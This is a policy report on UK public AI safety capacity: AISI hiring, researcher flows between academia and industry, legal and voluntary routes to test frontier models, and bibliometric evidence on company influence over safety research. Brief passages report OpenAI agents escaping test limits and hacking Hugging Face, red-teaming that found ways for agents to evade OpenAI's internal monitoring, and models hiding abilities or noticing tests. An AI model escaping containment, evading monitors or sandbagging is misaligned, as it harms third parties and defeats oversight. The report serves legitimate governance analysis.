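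AISI asked for help with recruitment in 2024. Top AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (January 2026). Government departments seldom hire that quickly. AISI also argued that it had to start work urgently and needed skills it could not find elsewhere in government.

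The Commission responded by piloting "Class Approvals", in which it agrees in advance to a number of appointments of a certain type and AISI can choose the individuals without seeking permission for each. AISI must interview candidates on technical skills and behaviour, and report regularly on whom it has hired. As AISI showed that it was meeting these conditions, the Commission let it make more appointments. Other organisations now use the same approach.

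The Commission also publishes the names of senior appointees. *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments for April to September 2025. Pay Band 2 is the director grade of the senior civil service, but the list includes software engineers and research engineers because an appointment can qualify on salary alone. This is a big concession by the civil service, where higher pay usually means managing more people.

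All 15 approvals were for temporary appointments of 24 months, the maximum according to the Institute for Government. The Commission must approve any extension at these senior levels. The earliest terms should run out in about spring 2027. Unless AISI gets extensions or holds open competitions for permanent posts, it could lose people just as they have learned how the institute works. A short term may suit someone on a break from a company career, but it is hard to persuade a researcher with a mortgage or plans for a long project to accept one.

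AISI doesn't appear to publish its staff turnover or how long people stay, so outsiders have only individual cases. Irving officially started in April 2024 and announced in May 2026 that he would leave for family reasons. The institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, quotes Yarin Gal, a former research director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that the institute's interim director returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ in August 2026. Three senior departures at a young institute do not establish a retention problem, especially as none of the three is known to have left for a frontier company.

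### How many safety researchers there are

AISI's count of more than 100 technical staff is one of the few public headcounts of people working on AI safety. The frontier companies do not regularly publish an equivalent number, and their totals would be hard to interpret. An engineer who trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons is doing safety work but also improving a product the company sells. AISI's number is also hard to interpret, because its technical staff include software engineers who build tools for the researchers.

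The PhD counts give a rough sense of how many people each side can hire from. In 2024, industry hired 288 new AI PhDs from the North American departments that answered the survey, nearly three for every technical employee AISI had. Most of these PhDs won't work on safety. But a frontier company could double its safety team by training or reassigning people it already employed, whereas AISI would have to persuade more than 100 people to join the government.

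### Loss or circulation

Whether these moves harm public research depends on what people do after they leave and how many return. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who left for industry between 2004 and 2018 with academics who moved between universities, so that both groups had been willing to change jobs. Three years after the move, those in industry published about 65% fewer papers a year and obtained more than six times as many patents, relative to the others. Patents started from a low base, and the chance of getting any in a year rose by only six percentage points. The fall in papers matters more for public research, because other researchers can read and build on a paper.

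Some of the people who left may have wanted to stop writing papers anyway, in which case the move itself had less effect. But the two groups had followed similar paths before the job changes, which counts against this explanation. The successor study by Jurowetzki and colleagues also found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they joined companies.

The case for circulation is that knowledge also flows back. Many company researchers keep publishing, and some work with academics. Houssard studied about 9,000 AI papers with public code and found that mixed teams from universities and companies had more successful papers and code than purely academic teams. But the mixed teams' questions and ways of working were closer to industry's. Academics in such teams gain readers and probably resources, but the companies' interests influence what they study.

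Researchers move from companies back to universities less freely than ideas do. Only 7% of new computing faculty in North America came from industry in 2022, down from 13% in 2019. The share of AI academics with a second job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, according to payroll records, which miss most consulting. A second job lets academics stay at the university but leaves them less time for their work there. Second jobs and moves between universities and companies can also create conflicts of interest.

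The evidence suggests that universities lost researchers to companies more than they exchanged them, at least up to 2021. The recent rise in PhDs choosing academia could change that if they stay. AISI has benefited from people moving between sectors, because it can hire those who have already learned to work on frontier models at companies. Irving brought experience he could not have gained at a university. He is now leaving to start a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that will work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. The UK government is losing him as a full-time chief scientist, although he will continue to advise AISI.

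## Access to company models: by permission, by law and from the inside

AISI can offer its recruits early access to frontier models only because companies agree to share them. Access can range from having a customer account to working in the company's office, and each kind lets researchers answer different safety questions.

| Access | What an outsider can do | Safety questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
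| Ordinary use | Send requests to the model, as customers do | How often does the product give harmful answers, and how easily can users trick it? |
| Safeguards off | Use a version that does not block dangerous requests | What could the model do for someone who got past the safeguards? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on new examples | Do the safeguards survive retraining? Did the model hide an ability in earlier tests? |
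| Internal reasoning and weights | Read what the model writes before it answers, and examine or change its weights (its trained parameters) | Did the model notice it was in a test? Does it behave well for a bad reason? |
| Access like an employee's | See unreleased models, internal documents and tools, and question staff | How does the company use and monitor its own models? Is its public account accurate? |

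Testers with ordinary access pay only for tokens, but they learn little about what a model can do. If a model refuses to break into a network, the tester learns that the safeguard worked on that attempt. The model may still be capable of the attack, which is why AISI ran OpenAI's models on its hardest cyber range with the safeguards disabled.

A model may do badly on a test because it can't do the task or because its training has led it to hold back. Fine-tuning can help show which. For example, a few hundred worked examples are too few to teach a model to hack from scratch, so a large jump in its hacking score after training on them suggests that it already had the ability.

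Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but companies often show customers only a summary. The full text can reveal that a model suspected it was being tested and behaved accordingly. But things a model never writes down can also influence it, so some researchers want the weights, which let them measure what happens inside the model. Studying how a behaviour developed also requires copies of the model saved during training, like those of o3 in the reward-seeking study.

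Employee-like access lets an assessor study the company as well as the model, but it does not always include other kinds of access. For example, an assessor may be allowed to read internal reports but not to retrain the model. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model and examine every parameter without learning how its developer trained it.

### AISI's access by agreement

AISI has no legal right to this access. Companies and governments agreed on pre-deployment testing at the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, but the agreement was not binding. In 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee asked the next government to name the developers that had refused.

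Access improved after that, and leading companies have let AISI test many of their models before release. A voluntary arrangement has advantages. Companies can share an unfinished model, or one with its safeguards off, without lawyers on each side arguing over what the law requires. They also have reason to cooperate, because AISI may find a weakness they missed.

However, AISI can't require companies to cooperate. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that under a voluntary system a company may still refuse early access to a new model, keep an incident to itself, or do nothing when public testers disagree with it about how safe a model is. Even if AISI had full access and concluded that a model was dangerous, the company could still release it.

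### How the White House interrupted AISI's access

AISI also depends on the US government, because most of the companies it works with are American. Earlier in 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. By July, the White House was deciding which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. That month, a parliamentary committee warned that foreign powers could cut Britain off from key technologies, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

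In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It did not publish the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not see what role, if any, the framework gave foreign testers.

In September Anthropic withheld a new model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to other partners. On 22 September, as Kelly reported, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

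Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

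The US official said that a model that is very good at finding software flaws could find them in American government systems, so the White House wanted those systems secure before partners got the model. The official also said that the US had followed this policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", but AISI had published its tests of Mythos Preview in May. Either the US had reviewed earlier models first without publicising it, or the policy was newer or less strict than the official suggested.

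Anthropic appears to have complied. It declined to comment to Politico, but AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model. OpenAI's response is less clear, because it declined to comment to Bloomberg and did not confirm the request to Kelly. AISI could still pay to use the models released on 22 September like any other customer, but it could no longer test them before the public had them.

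On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The dates of the request and the reversal are not public, so the restriction may have lasted longer than 17 days. Neither the administration nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters, whose account appeared in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). By December AISI had published results for two OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled, so OpenAI at least was cooperating closely again.

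The 17-day interruption ended without a public quarrel, and AISI's relationship with the companies survived. The US also had a plausible reason for wanting to go first, so the interruption's importance is easy to exaggerate. But if a company releases a model during such an interruption, AISI loses the chance to test it before release, even if relations remain good.

The British government also had no formal way to object. It had signed no public agreement that the US could be accused of breaking, and British law gave it no right to access the companies' models. A request from one office in Washington was apparently enough to stop a company sharing a model with an allied government's testers. AISI's money, staff and computing power made no difference, and the companies' willingness to cooperate may have made little.

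### What the European Commission can demand

The EU can rely on a law, the AI Act, which applies to companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these companies since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

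Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model if a company's documents do not settle whether the company is obeying the law, or to investigate "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can request access through the interface that customers' software uses or through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. It can fine a company solely for refusing access.

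This clearly covers ordinary use. It probably also covers versions with safeguards turned off, and perhaps fine-tuning and access to the weights, but a company could challenge such a demand in court.

It is much less clear whether the Commission can demand access to a model that is still inside a company. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before that point. On the most natural reading, the Commission cannot evaluate a model that a company has trained but not yet supplied to anyone.

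Other parts of the Act cover the period before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. According to the Act's preamble, developers of such models should also evaluate them before first putting them on the market. Once a model is on the market, the Commission can therefore ask what the company did during development, but this is different from testing the model while the company can still decide not to release it.

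Companies also use powerful models themselves, sometimes long before customers can. According to the preamble, a developer's obligations should not apply to a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose unreleased model writes most of the code for its public products might not qualify for this exemption, but the courts have not settled the point.

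The research exemption is already in dispute. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Some lawyers argued that the law did not cover such testing because of the exemption. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

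The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which in the Act means planned trials outside the laboratory. OpenAI did not plan for its agents to attack Hugging Face, so this exclusion does not clearly apply. The Commission still has a reasonable case that an experiment stops being internal once it damages someone else's systems, though the Act does not say so explicitly.

For now, the Commission can compel a company to give it access to a model on the EU market, but it may have to wait until the model is released there. AISI can get access months earlier if the company agrees and the US government doesn't object.

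### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators have recently gained a third route, working inside a company as embedded assessors with nearly the same access as its staff. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given such access to six people from METR. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

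OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR had already shown what this kind of access can uncover. A researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. Nobody could have discovered this by testing a finished model from outside, even with the weights. METR published the findings in October as *Red-Teaming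 OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, and OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models.

Redactions could leave readers unable to judge how serious a problem is, for example if a company removes the name of an unreleased model or the share of its training that went unmonitored. Other redactions, such as removing the details of a working cyberattack, protect the public and leave the finding intact. Anthropic's promise to keep redactions narrow is therefore valuable, although readers have to trust the assessors to object if the company breaks it. OpenAI's right to remove confidential information is potentially much wider, because almost everything about an unreleased model is confidential.

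Delays can also weaken a report. If assessors find a problem two weeks before a release and publish two months after it, customers and governments learn of it too late to affect the release decision. The company will have known in time, which is very useful, but no one else could have acted on the finding before the release.

Anthropic compared its METR assessors to resident bank examiners, the officials who work inside large banks. The two do similar daily work, but their legal positions differ. Bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank would break the law by sending them away, whereas METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic invited in. None of the embedded assessors at either company works for a government, so the public depends on what they can publish.

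### What open-weight models make possible

Researchers can use open-weight models without asking permission. AISI found that these trail closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability. In theory, every university in Europe therefore has the first four kinds of access in the table to a model about half a year behind the frontier.

AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the best closed models can complete tasks between about a third and just over half as long. With a doubling time of three months, the range is between a fifth and two-fifths.

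Many questions about how models work do not depend on that difference. Researchers can test how easily a model's safeguards can be removed, plant a hidden weakness and try to detect it, or look inside a model for signs that it is lying. If a method for detecting lies fails on an open-weight model, researchers have little reason to trust it on a newer one. A method that succeeds may still fail on the newer model, which may have a different design or be better at hiding things.

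Open-weight models are much less useful for learning about a particular company's product. Researchers cannot use them to find out whether Anthropic's filters stop a determined attacker or whether OpenAI's training has made its latest model dishonest. The four-to-seven-month gap applies only to hacking, and it may be wider or narrower for other dangerous abilities.

Researchers also have no guarantee that developers will keep releasing such models. Many of the strongest come from China, where companies could decide to stop or the government could restrict exports. Public researchers could still use the models they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind the newest ones every month.

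The short gap between closed and open-weight models also strengthens the case for testing closed models early. When AISI finds that an unreleased model can break into a company network, it learns roughly what anyone may be able to do four to seven months later with an open-weight model, whose developer cannot restore safeguards once they are removed. Governments can use those months to prepare. If AISI has to wait for the open-weight version, criminals will get the model on the same day as AISI.

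### British proposals for legal access

The July incident at Hugging Face led MPs to ask whether voluntary access was still enough. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, put the question to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in a letter on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

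Byrne's committee opened an inquiry on 13 October. According to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with AISI and other matters.

In the resulting report, published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The second was the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models, and the third was the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. Others included weak controls on models that companies are training or using internally, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a deployment. The MPs made recommendations on all ten and said that the UK might also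 need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention.

These powers depend on each other, because a right to test a model would achieve little if the government could not act on the result, and a power to stop deployment would be hard to use well without independent evidence. The committee also addressed internal models directly, and a British law that did the same would cover an area where EU law is unclear.

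Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed something looser on 30 November. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called for international agreement on four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
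- AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The third principle is independent verification, which the committee found missing. Burnham did not say who would choose the experts, what they could see or what would happen if a company refused them. METR's assessors at Anthropic might already satisfy this principle. Burnham offered AISI's help with independent evaluation and asked companies to be transparent, which leaves access voluntary. He hopes to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

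On 19 October the government proposed a narrower power of its own in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as energy and water. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and further regulations to follow.

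Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, read it much more broadly. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* argued that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. A developer could be covered because an energy company used its model. If Smith is right, the bill would give the UK some compulsory access without a separate AI law. That access would still depend on a link to essential services, so a new model that no such service used might not be covered. At the end of November the bill had not yet become law.

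### The case against compulsory access

On 6 December, business secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a legal duty to test models before release. He was mainly concerned that companies would respond by keeping their newest models out of Britain, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to models if a new regulator were created. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

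Some evidence suggests that companies hold back models from stricter markets. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. But the UK had no frontier AI law at the time, so something else must explain its 7%, such as data protection rules or commercial choices. The EU's extra four percentage points are a better guide to the AI Act's possible effect, though they may also have other causes. The figures also cover only public releases, so they do not show whether companies would stop cooperating with testers.

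Reynolds also argued that no single country could pass such a law. The EU has shown that a bloc of 27 countries can, and Britain could copy the EU's powers closely enough that companies already complying with EU law would have little extra to do. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Both may be right, since a company can accept those terms or leave, and its choice depends largely on how valuable it thinks the British market is.

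Security is a separate objection, and its strength depends on the kind of access. If AISI sends requests to a model that stays on the company's computers, nobody can steal the weights from AISI. A law that required companies to hand over copies of the weights would create another place to steal them from, and a government laboratory would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. A sensible law could require testing on the company's own machines and reserve direct access to the weights for questions that can't be answered any other way.

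Companies also have trade secrets to protect, including their training methods. Governments already handle such secrets when they inspect banks or approve medicines, usually by making it a crime for officials to disclose them. This protects the companies but can leave the public with little more than the regulator's conclusion. An access law would need to specify what AISI must publish as well as what it must keep secret, or it could reproduce the redaction problem inside government.

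An access law would have had the most difficulty with the events that made it seem urgent. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a condition on selling models in Britain would not have applied to it. For the models released on 22 September, a British law would have subjected the companies to conflicting demands from the British and American governments. Because the White House had made only a request, the companies could perhaps have cited their duty to Britain and declined. If it had issued a binding order, they would probably have obeyed it and delayed the British release.

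An international agreement could avoid that conflict, provided the US accepted it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) had promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", and recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in mills achieved little until it created factory inspectors in 1833. Those inspectors could enter the mills because all of them were in Britain, but many AI companies are based abroad.

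## How company dominance affects what is studied and checked

Laws and agreements on access determine whether outsiders can examine a company's model. Companies may also influence which questions researchers ask, including researchers who never work for them. Critics of company dominance argue roughly as follows:

1. Companies hold most of the inputs that AI research needs.
2. Whoever holds the inputs largely chooses the questions.
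3. Companies choose different questions from the ones that matter most for public safety.
4. Some important safety questions therefore go unstudied.

The conclusion also depends on nobody else taking up the questions companies don't study. Most of the evidence is bibliometric, meaning it comes from counts of papers, topics, authors and citations. It supports the first claim well but the others only in part.

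### Who holds the inputs

The best-known early evidence comes from *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), which measured how AI research changed after 2012. That year, a program trained on graphics chips unexpectedly and easily won ImageNet, an image recognition contest. Its method, deep learning, soon took over AI research, and researchers without such chips were at a disadvantage. Ahmed and Wahed used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, ten of them in AI. For each AI conference, they built a weighted mix of the other conferences that matched its path before 2012, then used the mix to estimate how the AI conference would have developed without the breakthrough.

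Compared with that estimate, large technology companies published about 44 more papers a year at each AI conference, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 about six fewer. Most of the growth in company papers came from work with universities, especially the top 50, so the "compute divide" also separated rich universities from poorer ones. However, the method shows only the overall effect of deep learning's rise, so Ahmed and Wahed had to infer the role of computing power from the words researchers used in their papers.

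*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most computing for their time. The share built by university labs fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of company researchers were building 81% of them.

Companies' advantage is in AI models and the means to build them. They do not dominate the research literature in the same way. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) found that between 2021 and 2025 universities still produced the most AI preprints, which are papers posted online before journals or conferences review them. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of papers with a company author at five leading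 conferences has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021.

### Whether the inputs decide the questions

A company can influence academic research without funding or restricting it. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that researchers could download and study cheaply. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers studying BERT and related models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, reaching 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. Academics chose these projects freely, but Google had made questions about these models much cheaper to study than others.

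However, academics seem to leave a topic, or find a company partner, as it becomes more expensive. Across 1.2 million papers in 25 areas of machine learning, a 10% rise in the use of terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%.

Houssard tested whether company involvement narrows research, using Shannon entropy to measure the variety of topics. Entropy is zero if every paper covers the same topic and rises as papers spread more evenly over more topics. Academic papers were more varied than company papers in all four areas of AI examined, and they combined topics in less conventional ways. Papers by mixed teams of academics and company researchers resembled company papers on both measures.

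Purely academic papers were also the most likely to go from preprint to full publication. About 23% did, compared with 14% of the mixed teams' papers and 5% of the companies'. Academics need formal publications for their careers, while company researchers can stop at a preprint. Houssard calls the overall pattern "asymmetrical convergence", meaning that academic and company habits move closer together but the companies gain more from it. The convergence happens mainly in mixed teams, which wrote about 16% of the papers. Purely academic teams wrote nearly 80% and largely kept to their own norms.

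Other studies find weaker effects. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) identified funders from the acknowledgements in 49,811 conference papers. Companies funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022, while public and nonprofit bodies funded 51%. Company-funded papers drew on a slightly narrower range of work, with 77% of their references going to the ten most cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for papers with none. Company-funded papers also cited one another more than average, but papers in the other two groups had an even stronger tendency to cite their own group.

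*Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more direct counter-evidence. In joint papers at two top conferences, most first authors were academics, and first authors usually do most of the work. The study also found little sign that companies' practical needs had influenced the papers' content. Most of the institutions involved were Chinese, so the result may not apply to Europe. Still, together with the small differences Gnewuch and Ruas found, it suggests that companies affect academic topics more by changing what is affordable than by giving instructions.

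### What companies study about safety

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety topics that companies and universities choose, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

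Most of the papers came from the OpenAlex database. The researchers added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, because the database misses much of what companies publish themselves. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "alignment", then had a language model discard papers that only used the words in passing. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A language model put each into one of eight categories:

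- testing and evaluation
- alignment before release
- risks after release
- ethics and bias
- AI agents
- interpretability, the study of how models work inside
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

For most comparisons, Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Counted this way, the companies wrote 30% of the generative AI papers in the sample but received 60% of the citations (119,845, compared with 78,858 for the universities). Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the top four universities combined. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities.

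The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing, while work on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues were especially concerned about deployment, when people are using a model in products. They searched all the generative AI papers for terms linked to eight sensitive areas, such as "clinician" for medicine or "sycophancy" (a model's tendency to flatter its user) for behaviour. Only 4% of company papers matched, compared with 6% of university papers, and they concluded that companies "severely neglect" these risks.

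The table gives their counts, along with the rate per 1,000 generative AI papers from each group.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 | Companies, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
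| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

As a share of their total output, companies published much less than universities on medicine, misinformation and finance, twice as much on accuracy, which customers notice, and about the same on persuasion and disclosure. If companies had matched the universities' 6%, they would have published about 26 more papers in just over five years. More strikingly, neither group published much. No paper in the sample dealt with people becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them, although families had already sued the company Character.AI over this. Only four dealt with how companies moderate and filter what their systems produce.

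Keyword searches are a crude way to find such work. A paper about patients that never mentions a hospital, a clinician or health insurance would not count as medical. Many papers that did match were not about safety, including about three quarters of the medical ones. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, and these often include tests for persuasion or misuse. All six universities are American, so the study gives no direct evidence about European research.

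### Why the gaps exist, and whether they are the wrong ones

Strauss and colleagues give a commercial and an intellectual explanation for the companies' choices. The commercial explanation is that a company that studies how its product harms people creates evidence for lawsuits and regulators. The intellectual explanation is that much alignment research grew out of concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Researchers with this concern tend to see the model as the danger and give less attention to the product around it. A public institute that hired the same people could end up with the same priorities.

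Bibliometrics can't show whether those priorities are wrong, because that depends on what public safety requires. People who mainly fear that a model will help terrorists build a biological weapon will want most of the research to happen before release, because afterwards may be too late. Those mainly worried about bad medical advice or manipulative chatbots will want researchers to study how people use the products.

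*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) argues that the usual definition of AI safety leaves out harms that people already suffer, particularly racism against Black people. The study covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from about 35 a year (0.5% of the total) to nearly 1,300 (6.4%), overtaking papers on AI ethics. Of the safety papers, 94% relied on automated measurements, and only 11% mentioned harms that directly affect society, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

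Part of the contrast comes from Silva's definitions. A language model assigned each paper to a single class, and papers mainly about harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, fell under "ethics", so they would rarely count as safety. The definitions don't explain the reliance on automated measurements as well, and that reliance suggests that few safety researchers observe real users. Silva did not separate company papers from university ones, so the study can't show that companies caused the pattern. It does update one part of Strauss and colleagues' work by showing that the lack of attention to people extends across the leading conferences.

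Similarly, Silva notes that most company safety policies set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. If these policies determine which tests companies build, and outsiders use the same tests, a company's definition of safety can spread well beyond its own staff.

### Whether outsiders can check the results

Besiroglu and colleagues were mainly concerned about scrutiny. They argued that academics can criticise a technology more freely because their employers have not invested in it. As an example, they cited Google's reported dismissal of an employee who had helped write a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. But academics who can't build or obtain the largest models are less able to scrutinise them, and the companies have commercial reasons to keep details secret.

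One study measured secrecy by examining a random sample of NeurIPS papers, 94 of which presented new models. About 81% of the purely academic teams had released their code, compared with an estimated 49% of purely company teams. Code is important for checking a result because small choices in it can change that result. When another team tried to repeat 22 AI studies, it succeeded with six of the seven that had shared both code and data, but only five of the 15 that had shared data alone.

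Newer evidence suggests this gap has closed. Coakley and colleagues used language models to check 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024 for seven kinds of documentation, including code, data and hardware details. The share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%. Across 378 comparisons by conference, year and type of documentation, papers with a company author did better 200 times and purely academic papers 177 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Academic papers were ahead until 2017, and company papers have been ahead since.

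The two studies measured different things, since Coakley and colleagues counted any paper with at least one company author, including those led by academics. Coakley and colleagues also suggest that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage, which would make company papers more open while the companies' most important work became more secret. Developers withheld the training code for most of the notable models of 2025, which fits this explanation.

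Even a model that anyone can download may be hard to check. Chesterman and Loy describe "open-washing", in which a company releases a model's parameters but keeps its training data or testing methods private. Outsiders can then measure how the model behaves but often can't find out why. They may also be unable to tell whether it did well on a test because the answers were in its training data.

### What publication counts leave out

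Some of the most useful safety research inside companies never becomes a paper. For example, OpenAI has a system for monitoring its own agents, and outsiders learned of its weaknesses only because METR gained inside access. Companies also watch how customers use their products and adjust the models in response. Counting papers misses this work, so it may overstate how much companies neglect deployment. But unpublished work has limited value for public safety because nobody else can check or use it.

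Changes in the counts are just as hard to interpret, because a fall could mean that companies are doing less research, withholding more of it or publishing it elsewhere. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues suggest that it may have been holding back papers for competitive reasons, and that it had shifted from pure research to building the Gemini models. Gnewuch and Ruas report that company-funded papers fell from 11% of the conference total in 2020 to 9% in 2022, and suspect that companies were moving to preprints and their own websites.

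Joint papers are also hard to classify. Suppose a public grant paid for a paper with four authors, one of whom works at Google. Coakley and colleagues would count it as a company paper, Strauss and colleagues would give Google a quarter of the credit, and Gnewuch and Ruas would count it as publicly funded. Some researchers have two employers, as Yann LeCun did when he worked for New York University and Facebook at the same time. How a study counts these papers and researchers can make companies look more or less dominant.

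Citation counts are also an imperfect measure. Company-funded papers in Gnewuch and Ruas's sample had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for those with none. But researchers often cite a company paper because they used the tool it describes, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. The correlation between type of funding and citations was only 0.133, so funding type explains less than 2% of the variation in citations (the square of the correlation), not 13.3% as Gnewuch and Ruas state.

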